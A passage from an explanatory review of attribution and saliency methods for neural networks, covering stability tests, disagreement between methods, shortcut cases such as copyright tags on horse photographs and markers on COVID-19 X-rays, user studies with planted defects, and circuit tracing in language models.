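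Gradient × input failed another stability test, in which a constant shift of the input left the network's outputs unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) credits this test to Kindermans and colleagues. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, any change in the explanation must be unwanted because the model behaves as before.

When the inputs are shifted, the result of a method that uses a baseline depends on whether the baseline shifts too. Subtracting 1 from both inputs of the small network didn't affect the integrated gradients as long as the baseline moved with them. Leaving the baseline at (0, 0) changes them from (−10/3, 13/3) to (−1, 0), because (0, 0) now stands for what used to be (1, 1). The new scores are correct for a comparison with that reference. The mistake is treating zero as "absent" without checking what zero means in the data.

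### Disagreement between methods

Attribution methods often agree on little, so running several and trusting what they agree on may not help when there is no correct map to compare them with. Sarpong and Commey report that when Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things, as removal scores and Shapley values do in the small network. Sarpong and Commey therefore consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting methods is right. That goes a little too far for practical purposes, because someone who wants to know what happens when x1 becomes 0 has a definite question, and only the removal score gives the answer to it.

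Agreement between attribution methods can be misleading. In many networks, proportional LRP and gradient × input give the same scores because they are the same calculation, so the second result adds no evidence. Guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP produce similar maps partly because both tend to resemble the input image. Agreement is more informative when the methods work differently and are unlikely to share errors.

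### What passing every test would show

A method that passed all these tests would produce maps that depend on the trained weights and the labels. The regions it ranked highest would affect the output more than others, at least for the replacements tested. It would also have found the planted features in networks built to rely on them. That would be a good reason to use its maps to decide which parts of an image to investigate in similar networks.

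No single score can measure all of these properties, because improving one can make another worse. Arrighi and colleagues compared ordinary image classifiers with ones trained to place images of the same class close together in an internal representation. Grad-CAM maps of the second group were generally more faithful by the study's measures and changed less when the image was slightly altered, but they also differed less from class to class. The results for overlap with the object were inconclusive. Which group's maps are better depends on whether the user needs a stable map or one that separates two classes.

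Most of the tests also report an average over many images. A method with an excellent average can still produce a wrong map for the scan a doctor is looking at, and the average won't show which maps are wrong. The tests don't establish that raising a feature with a positive score would raise the output either. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that this inference is unsafe for complete and linear methods.

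## What have attribution maps revealed, and do they help people?

Attribution maps have helped researchers catch image classifiers that gave correct answers by relying on irrelevant parts of the image. In the best-documented cases, the researchers then changed the part the map had pointed to and checked whether the output changed. Maps are much less useful to people who don't already know what to look for.

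### The tag on the horse photographs

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs used to compare image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC photographs. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its master's reactions. One classifier was a deep network first trained on ImageNet. The other was an older model, a Fisher-vector classifier, which summarizes the edge patterns in eight areas of the picture and passes the summaries to a linear classifier. The two recognized horses about equally well, with average precisions of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher-vector classifier.

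Their layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) maps looked very different. For one photograph, the network's map marked the horse and rider, but the Fisher-vector map mostly marked the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the photographs came from an automatic search of Flickr, and that the organizers and participants of the PASCAL VOC challenge hadn't noticed the tags for many years.

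Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph, and the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognized the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labeled the picture a horse. Removing the tag hardly affected the deep network's output.

The deep network's map would have been weak evidence by itself, because it came from LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 in every layer. Sixt and colleagues found that maps from this rule barely depend on the class, so this one might have marked the horse regardless of what the network relied on.

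Deep networks may learn the same shortcut. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained a VGG-16 network on the same photographs and analyzed it with a version of LRP that gives each pixel a range of possible scores. In one horse photograph, the tag had high relevance even at the low end of its range. The paper takes this as confirmation that the network relied on the tag, but removing the tag would be a more direct test.

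Checking maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which groups the maps for a class by similarity and lets a person look at the groups instead of every map. For the Fisher-vector classifier's horse maps, SpRAy found four groups: a horse and rider, a tag on an upright photograph, a tag on a wide photograph, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

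SpRAy also revealed a flaw in the deep network that people had missed when checking its maps by eye. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the type of padding strongly affected its output.

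Maps of networks that play video games suggested hypotheses too. In Atari Pinball, the LRP maps of a trained network ignored the flippers. Lapuschkin and colleagues watched the games and found that the network nudged the table to roll the ball back and forth over a scoring switch. For Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, they measured each object's relative relevance:

r = (relevance on the object / total relevance) · (area of the frame / area of the object)

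An object that covers 2% of the screen and has 10% of the relevance gets a value of 5, the ratio of the two. Over six training runs, relevance rose first for the ball, then for the paddle, and later for the edges of the wall, where the networks had begun to dig tunnels. Gradient maps of the same networks gave no weight to the tunnels. The shift in the LRP maps matched how the networks played, but it doesn't prove they were planning ahead.

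### Markings on chest X-rays

In 2020, several groups reported networks that accurately detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks on similar data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The 408 positive X-rays came from an online collection drawn mostly from websites and figures in scientific papers, and the 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources could therefore help a network predict the label.

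The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from a region of Spain. Simpler models had the same problem. The drop persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in what the labels meant didn't explain it. Networks trained on the Spanish data did badly on the original data too.

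To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues made maps with expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, in this case COVID-negative X-rays from the training data. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but frequently also highlighted laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body. Other highlighted areas included the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders.

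DeGrave and colleagues preferred this kind of method partly because they believed it was guaranteed to assign importance only to important pixels. But expected gradients is complete and linear, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to it, and a high score for a marker doesn't establish how the network responds when the marker changes. DeGrave and colleagues tested that response directly by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders usually appeared in positive images. For comparison, they made 1,000 similar changes with random patches of the same size.

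| Change | Change in log-odds of COVID-19 | Effect on the odds | Random changes with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative X-ray gets the positive one's marker | +13.85 | About 1,000,000 times higher | 4 of 1,000 |
| Positive X-ray gets the negative one's marker | −5.63 | About 280 times lower | 0 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a negative X-ray move to the top corners | +6.57 | About 710 times higher | 4 of 1,000 |

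This is good evidence because the random patches control for the effect of an unfamiliar image. The figures come from individual X-rays, so they don't show how often the markers determined the prediction.

DeGrave and colleagues also found clues without saliency maps. They trained other networks to make negative X-rays look positive, and vice versa. These networks often changed the markers and the edges of the image, as well as the opacity of the lungs. Even simple averages of all the X-rays from each source differed in their markers and edges.

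Testing on another hospital's images showed that something was wrong, but not why. Such testing can also miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found differences in patient positioning in both datasets, so some of the performance that remained on the Spanish data may also have come from shortcuts.

A saliency map is less suited to finding shortcuts that have no particular location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether networks that were each designed to detect one type of shortcut could separate COVID-positive from COVID-negative X-rays. In COVIDx, a widely available dataset, differences in sharpness and contrast were enough to separate the two groups. Three datasets curated by medical professionals had no such shortcuts. If a network relies on sharpness, a map might highlight the ribs because they have clear edges,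 and a doctor could easily conclude that the network was examining the anatomy.

### Planted defects

Published discoveries don't show how often maps miss a problem or suggest one that doesn't exist. To measure this, researchers have to know what is wrong with a network before they look at its maps.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs using images in which they had placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then correctly classified 97% of test backgrounds that contained no animal, so it had learned to use the background.

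They compared maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marked only the background, using SSIM to measure similarity. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. They then used a second reference map that weighted the background by the network's attributions for the same background without the animal. Against this map, every method scored at least 0.78, and the two SmoothGrad variants scored highest. The maps picked up the background, but the ranking of the methods depended heavily on which reference map was treated as correct.

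Maps were much worse at exposing wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared each mislabelled image's map with its map from a network trained with the correct label. The two maps were similar, with a structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. The similarity isn't surprising, since a network that has learned to call a particular bird a dog may still use the pixels that show the bird.

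They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with a network's predictions and attribution maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These were the median ratings:

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
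| No defect | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the network with wrong labels mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong, so the network that relied on the background is a better test of the maps. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, its median rating was 2, compared with 4 for the normal network, and most participants said the map didn't highlight what they expected. With integrated gradients, the two networks got the same median rating.

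The paper concludes that people failed to identify defective models using attributions. That conclusion seems too strong for gradient and SmoothGrad maps, although some participants still recommended the defective network. Because all the participants saw maps, the study can't show how they would have rated the networks from the predictions alone.

### When nobody says what to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added such a comparison and varied what people knew in advance. They planted three spurious features (a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Each feature appeared in the training images of only one class.

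To confirm that a network relied on a feature, they added the feature to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the feature's class, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every combination of feature and class.

They then gave images containing the tag to both kinds of network and compared the resulting maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The higher the SSIM between a map and the ideal one, the more strongly the map suggests that the network relies on the tag.

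| Images | Method | Spurious network | Normal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

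The maps highlighted the tag for both the spurious and the normal networks. For the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient maps were even slightly closer to the ideal map. Someone who saw the tag highlighted would have had little reason to suspect one network more than the other.

Guided backpropagation scored highest for both kinds of network. That fits the evidence that it mostly recovers the image, since a tag has sharp edges. The normal networks may also have responded slightly to the tag, because the 10% limit allows a weak effect.

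None of the methods reliably exposed the blurred background. A map can highlight a background, but it can't show whether the network is responding to the background's content or its sharpness.

Adebayo and colleagues imitated someone who doesn't know about the tag by comparing the two networks' maps for images without it. Guided backpropagation gave fairly similar maps, with SSIMs of 0.64 to 0.75. The other methods scored 0.32 to 0.42, which is fairly weak similarity on the paper's scale. The paper concludes that the methods don't reveal the unknown feature, although these lower values mean the maps did differ. But in practice people usually have only one network, with no normal copy for comparison. Even if they had both, a difference between the maps of an untagged image wouldn't tell them that a tag was the problem.

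*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a way to score all types of explanation on this task. A high score would show that an explanation contains information about the spurious correlation, but a person would still have to notice and interpret it.

For their user study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They told one group about possible spurious features and didn't tell the other. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps and others saw only predictions. The study also tested TCAV, which measures how much a class score depends on a concept that the user has chosen, and influence functions, which show the training images that most affected a prediction. The ratings used the same scale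 from 1 to 5, and these were the medians:

| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who saw only predictions were willing to recommend the spurious network. SmoothGrad lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so the maps may have raised some doubts but didn't lead participants to reject the network. Telling people about possible spurious features didn't lower the SmoothGrad rating any further. Only the participants who had TCAV and knew about the possible features rejected the spurious network. TCAV requires someone to think of the feature first, so a user who never suspects a hospital tag won't test for one.

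To confirm a suspicion, the paper recommends choosing images that contain the suspected feature and computing attributions for the class that feature predicts. Because the normal networks' maps highlighted the tag so strongly, it seems wise to also remove the feature and see whether the prediction changes.

### Predicting the network, catching its errors and doing the task

An explanation can help people predict what a network will do, notice when it is wrong, or do their own task better. An explanation that helps with one of these may not help with the others. Someone might learn from maps that a network always relies on dogs' ears and still be unable to tell whether its breed prediction is right.

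*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) uses people's ability to predict a model's output as its criterion for understanding. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) describe a study by Alqaraawi and others in which LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images. The result is plausible because a map shows where the relevant evidence was in one image. To predict the output for another image, a person also needs to know how the network combines that evidence with everything else.

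Catching a model's errors is a separate skill, and an explanation can make it harder by making a wrong answer seem more credible. *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing explanations on people, measures whether they agree with a prediction after seeing its explanation and, in a separate task, whether they can tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. It covers Grad-CAM and three kinds of network with built-in explanations, in 19 studies with 50 participants each. The participants' average experience with machine learning was between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

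*HIVE* compares people's accuracy with chance. A result above chance shows that people could use the material they were given, but measuring how much the explanations contributed requires a comparison group that saw no explanations.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) raises two other objections to *HIVE*. It considers *HIVE*'s detailed ratings unreliable, because people differ greatly when they put numbers on vague concepts. It also points out that *HIVE* hides information that prototype-based networks use to reach their decisions. Those networks compare parts of an image with learned examples, so the second objection doesn't apply to Grad-CAM maps.

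*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether attribution maps help people classify images. The images came from ImageNet and Stanford Dogs, a collection of photos of dog breeds that are hard to tell apart, and some had been altered to fool the classifier. Overall, the maps helped no more than showing people the most similar training images. On the dog images, people working with an AI and its maps did worse than the AI alone.

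That last comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the maps. Most people know less about dog breeds than a trained classifier does, so they might do worse than the AI whenever they can overrule it, with or without a map. The comparison with training images is more informative about the maps. People can check the prediction against an image of a known breed, but a bright patch on the dog's face doesn't help them unless they already know which breed has a face like that.

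Nguyen and colleagues also found that automatic scores for attribution maps correlated poorly with how well people and the AI performed together. These scores might still measure faithfulness accurately, since a map can be perfectly faithful to a network without helping a person name the breed.

The same problem arises in medicine. Poolpol and colleagues mention a study by Wollek and others in which radiologists considered attention-based saliency maps useful, and the maps also did well on automatic measures. But radiologists can consider a map useful without making better diagnoses with it. In the breast-scan study, most of the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in one malignant example, even though their deletion scores differed substantially. A radiologist could have found several of those maps convincing without being able to tell which was the most faithful.

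These differences help explain why maps led to the discoveries about horses and X-rays but often failed in user studies. Lapuschkin and colleagues could compare two classifiers, inspect many images and edit the photographs to test a suspicion. DeGrave and colleagues already knew that their networks failed on data from elsewhere. Participants in the rating studies had to judge a network from the material they were given and couldn't run it on an altered image.

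### Using a map to repair a network

People who find that a network relies on a spurious feature can try to correct it. *Playing the Network Backward* cites 2023 work by Pahde and colleagues that used attributions to reveal and correct spurious behaviour in vision models, but also warns that flaws in an attribution method can carry over into the correction. For example, someone who trusted the maps of the normal networks in the 2022 experiment might try to fix their reliance on the tag, even though they barely relied on it.

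*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes several ways to repair a network. People can remove the unwanted input features and retrain the network, disable the internal features that respond to them, or mark the wrong parts of each explanation and penalize those attributions during training. The paper measures an explanation's usefulness by how much the repair improves performance on test data.

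If a fifth of the horse photographs in the test set also have a copyright tag, a classifier that stops using the tag may score lower, even though it would do better on ordinary photographs. Researchers should therefore measure the improvement on images where the shortcut no longer works, such as photographs with the tags removed or X-rays from another hospital.

A cleaner map isn't enough to show that a repair has worked. The single-example correction on BlockMNIST produced cleaner maps, but ordinary networks already make little use of the uninformative block, so the correction may have improved the explanations more than the decisions.

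For medical images, it may be easier to fix the data before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists patient positioning and text annotations among the shortcuts that have held back medical AI. It describes AutoQC, software that summarizes a large collection of X-rays and selects some for a person to check. This can catch a problem before a network learns from it, but only if the software looks for that kind of problem.

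A small example shows how a penalty on attributions can work and how it can fail. Let x1 be 1 if a photograph has a tag, let x2 be 1 if it shows a horse, and let each be 0 otherwise. Suppose x1 and x2 are equal in every training photograph. The functions x1 + x2 and 2·x2 then give the same training outputs, but a penalty on the gradient for x1 favours 2·x2. For a horse without a tag, (0, 1), that function gives a score of 2 instead of 1.

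Training could also satisfy the penalty with this function:

f(x1, x2) = x2 + 2·ReLU(x1 − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(x1 − 0.75)

It gives the same outputs on the training photographs, and its gradient for x1 is zero at both x1 = 0 and x1 = 1. A gradient map would therefore assign the tag zero importance on every training photograph. But the two ReLU terms add 1 to the output when the tag is present, so removing the tag from a horse photograph still lowers the output from 2 to 1.

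## Why does a ranking of inputs fall short of a chain of reasoning?

A chain of reasoning puts intermediate conclusions in order and shows which follow from which. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that recognizes rectangles. Some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final part checks that there are four right angles.

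For a picture of a rectangle, a good saliency map would highlight the same outline whether the network recognized rectangles correctly or only checked for two pairs of parallel sides. The second network would also accept a slanted parallelogram, which the first would reject, but the maps would not show this difference. Knowing the steps a network takes helps us predict what it will do with inputs we haven't tried.

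Much of the difference between a saliency map and a chain of reasoning comes from how attribution methods are defined, so simple functions are enough to show it.

### Scores don't show how features combine

As the first section noted, Shapley values at (1, 1) are the same for a function that needs both inputs, such as ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and one for which either is enough, such as min(1, x1 + x2). Integrated gradients also gives these two functions the same scores. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the first function is flat for half the distance and then rises, while the second rises first and then stays flat. The average derivative for each input is ½ in both cases. The plain average (x1 + x2)/2 gets the same scores too, even though each input adds its half regardless of the other.

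| Function | Output with only one input present | Integrated gradients and Shapley values | Gradient | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | 0 | (½, ½) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| min(1, x1 + x2) | 1 | (½, ½) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | ½ | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

Suppose the inputs are a steady income and a clean credit record, and the output decides a loan. An applicant with both would get the same explanation from all three lenders. If she lost her job, the first lender would turn her down but the second wouldn't.

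The gradient and removal scores do distinguish these functions, but they don't distinguish some others. At (1, 1), both methods give scores of (1, 1) for x1 + x2 − 1 and for ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), although the inputs interact only in the second function.

An input can also score 0 even when the function depends on it. The function XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), changing an input from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if we change it first and lowers the output by 1 if we change it second. Shapley values average these two effects, so both inputs score 0, even though the output depends entirely on them.

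One remedy is to score pairs of features as well. The interaction between two inputs is the effect of adding both minus the effects of adding each one alone:

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

The interaction between two yes-or-no inputs is the change in output from turning both on, minus the changes from turning on each alone. It is 1 for the function that needs both inputs, −1 for the one that needs either, 0 for the average and −2 for XOR. But an image of 100 × 100 pixels has about 50 million pairs of pixels, and a rule can involve three or more features together. A rule for 20 yes-or-no features has to specify an output for about a million combinations, which 20 scores can't do. Even a complete list of interactions would only describe how the output depends on the inputs, and a network can produce the same dependence through different steps.

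### Different steps, same map

Gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and SHAP always give the same scores to two networks that compute the same function, a property called implementation invariance. DeepLIFT and LRP lack this property. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argues for it on the grounds that credit and blame for an output don't involve implementation details. Two sets of weights can produce the same function, and random initialization may decide which set a network ends up with. It would be undesirable for the scores to depend on that.

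*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* adds that without this property, the scores might carry information about things like the architecture. But someone who wants to know the steps needs information about the implementation, which the scores leave out.

Two networks can compute the largest of three numbers in different steps. One computes max(max(a, b), c) and the other computes max(a, max(b, c)). For the input (5, 3, 4), the first network takes the larger of 5 and 3, which is 5, and compares it with 4. The second takes the larger of 3 and 4, which is 4, and compares it with 5. Their intermediate results differ, but their outputs are the same for every input, so an implementation-invariant method gives both networks the same attributions.

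The following scores use the baseline (0, 3, 0), where the output is 3. Each network computes the larger of two numbers p and q as p + ReLU(q − p).

| Method | max(max(a, b), c) | max(a, max(b, c)) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Shapley values | (1.5, 0, 0.5) | (1.5, 0, 0.5) |
| DeepLIFT | (2, 0, 0) | (1.25, 0, 0.75) |

DeepLIFT gives different scores because it uses ratios of finite changes instead of derivatives. *Axiomatic Attribution* explains that the chain rule doesn't generally hold for such ratios. (The formula it gives is for a single chain of one-number functions, where the ratios do multiply correctly. The problem arises when several inputs meet, as they do here.)

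The DeepLIFT scores show that the two networks differ, but no one could infer from (1.25, 0, 0.75) that the second network compared b with c first. A method must break implementation invariance to reveal a network's steps, but that isn't enough.

Guided backpropagation shows this even more clearly. A network can compute x1 − x2 directly or as ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1). At (1, 2), the direct version has no ReLU, so its guided map is the gradient, (1, −1). In the other version, the first unit is inactive and the second receives a negative gradient, so the rule blocks both and the map is (0, 0). This second map depends on how the network computes the difference but misrepresents that computation, because it suggests that neither input matters.

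Some implementation differences, such as renumbering the hidden units or doubling the weights into a ReLU and halving the weights out of it, don't change anything we would call a reasoning step. A useful account of a network's reasoning would have to stay the same under these changes but still show the order of the comparisons.

### Opposing paths cancel

The gradient for an input is a single number that adds up the contributions of all the active paths from that input to the output. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 100 units, each input has 100 × 100 × 100 paths to the output, or one million.

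In the small network, the gradient of −1 for x1 at (2, 1) is the sum of 2 through h1 and −3 through h2. If the output weight of h2 were −2 instead, the contributions would cancel and the gradient for x1 would be 0. This would correctly measure sensitivity, because slightly raising x1 would leave the score unchanged. But the network would still use x1 in two calculations, one for the class and one against it.

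*Playing the Network Backward* keeps these contributions apart. It treats random journeys through the network as moves in a two-player game that starts at the output. A journey stops if it reaches an inactive unit. Otherwise, it moves to a unit or input in the layer below with a probability proportional to the size of the connecting weight, and a negative weight passes the turn to the other player. Each unit along the way contributes a multiplier equal to the total size of the weights leading into it, which makes up for turning those weights into probabilities.

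In the small network, the weights into the output have a total size of 6, and those into each hidden unit have a total size of 2. Every path that reaches an input therefore has a multiplier of 6 × 2 = 12.

| Journey from the output | Probability | Negative weights crossed | Contribution to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| To h1, then x1 | 1/6 | 0 | 2 for x1 |
| To h1, then x2 | 1/6 | 0 | 2 for x2 |
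| To h2, then x1 | 1/4 | 1 | −3 for x1 |
| To h2, then x2 | 1/4 | 2 | 3 for x2 |
| To h3, where it stops | 1/6 | – | None |

The positive journeys add up to (2, 5) and the negative ones to (3, 0). Subtracting the second total from the first gives the gradient, (−1, 5). *Playing the Network Backward* proves that this works for ReLU networks in general, and that a second game does the same for the αβ family of LRP rules.

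A map only adds up the journeys that end at each input, so two networks can have the same map but different distributions over journeys. For positive inputs, ReLU(x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1) both equal x2, and both have the gradient (0, 1). In the first network, every journey goes to x2. In the second, half of all journeys go to x1 with a negative sign and a quarter go there with a positive sign, and their contributions cancel.

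The paper measures such differences with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no journeys in common:

H = √(1 − Σ √(P(journey)·Q(journey)))

P and Q are the probabilities of the same journey in the two networks. If we line up the hidden units of the two example networks, they share only one journey, which has probability 1 in the first and ¼ in the second. The sum is ½, so H is about 0.71, even though the maps are identical.

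Real networks show a similar pattern. When the researchers randomized a network's layers one at a time, starting at the output, the distance rose from the first randomized layer onwards and levelled off near its value for a fully random network. Some maps changed much less. On one vision transformer, the LRP map's rank correlation with the original was still 0.45 after full randomization. Images whose maps stayed similar were not noticeably more likely to have similar distributions, and the correlation between the two measures was never stronger than 0.19.

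This account explains what a saliency map leaves out, but it doesn't supply the chain of reasoning. The distance shows that two calculations differ without describing either of them, and a person could hardly follow a probability for each of a million journeys. According to the paper, the architecture also doesn't determine a unique game, and other games might give other insights.

### Scoring the units in between

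Input scores skip the intermediate steps, so an obvious response is to score the hidden units too. In the small network, labelling each connection with the sending unit's activity times the connection's weight would recover the step-by-step account from the first section. The labels on the connections into h1 and h2, plus any bias, add up to each unit's weighted sum, so they show what went into each intermediate quantity.

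Larger networks have too many units for anyone to test each one separately. A direct test called activation patching runs the network on two inputs, copies one unit's activation from the second run into the first, and measures how much the output changes. Attribution patching, which Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, credit to Syed and colleagues, estimates these changes from gradients. For each unit, the estimate is

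(activation in the second run − activation in the first run) · ∂f/∂(activation)

One backward pass gives the derivatives for all the units, so this takes far less computation. But the estimate has the same weakness as gradient saliency. If the output is flat around the unit's activation in the first run, the estimated change is 0, however large the actual change is.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has taken this approach furthest. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most language models are transformers, in which attention layers move information between positions in the text and feed-forward layers then process each position separately. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) aimed to draw a graph of the steps that lead from a prompt to the next token.

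Ameisen and colleagues used learned features as the steps in the chain of reasoning instead of the model's own units, because a single unit often responds to many unrelated concepts. One suspected reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units and so must spread each concept across many of them. To learn the features, they trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward layers with only a few features active at once. Their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million.

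With the transcoder in place of its feed-forward layers, the small model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. These were prompts that the original model got right but with less than 80% confidence, so the match might be better on easier text.

To study one prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back in and keep the attention patterns fixed at their original values. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, and each feature affects the next linearly, so the labels on a feature's incoming connections add up to its input, as they do for h1 and h2. The result is called an attribution graph.

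For example, the model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word activates features for outputting its first letter in the right position in the acronym. These activate features for "DAG", which raise that token's score. A saliency map of the prompt could highlight the same three words, but it wouldn't show that the model processed each letter separately before combining them.

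This is much closer to a chain of reasoning, but Ameisen and colleagues describe several limits:

- The corrected model has the same outputs as the original on that prompt, but it may produce them by a different mechanism. To check, they changed individual features and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The results mostly agreed in general terms, with some deviations.
- The graph shows what information the attention layers moved, but not why they moved it. The word "National" had little effect in the example, possibly because it acts mainly through the attention patterns.
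- The graphs are large. Removing the least influential parts cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. A person then has to group the features and decide what they mean.

A graph that includes only active features also misses the effect of inputs that switch a feature off. For example, the function min(1, x1 + x2) can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), and its hidden unit is inactive at (1, 1). The graph would show the output coming entirely from the constant 1, with no connection to either input, even though the inputs switched the unit off.

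Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) presented a way to explain attention patterns and add the explanations to the graphs. Researchers from several other organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have worked with Anthropic on replications and extensions, which they published on the interpretability research website Neuronpedia. Anthropic described the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps when it released its software in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

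### Do scores for inner features predict their effects?

Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether standard attribution methods work on learned features. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder that represents the activity of one of its layers as 32,768 features. They trained two classifiers, a linear one and a network with a hidden layer of 32 units, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive or negative. They scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input, using each feature's average value as the baseline.

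To check the scores, they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in how likely "wonderful" was, relative to "awful", as the next word. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and these changes across the 116 features tested. "Size" ignores the signs and "direction" includes them. An asterisk marks correlations that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

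| Classifier | Score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All three methods (identical here) | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | The classifier's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| One hidden layer | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| One hidden layer | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| One hidden layer | Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The scores were weakly related to how much a feature mattered and essentially unrelated to whether it made "wonderful" more or less likely. In the network with a hidden layer, the three methods agreed much more closely, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that their scores are causally faithful, which is consistent with what has been found for input features.

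The experiment is a harsh test because the scores explain the classifiers, while the interventions act on GPT-2. A feature can help predict whether a review is positive even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose between those two words. The low correlations are a reason not to treat such scores as causal claims about the language model, but they don't show that SHAP misdescribed the classifier. The study also covers only one layer of one small model.

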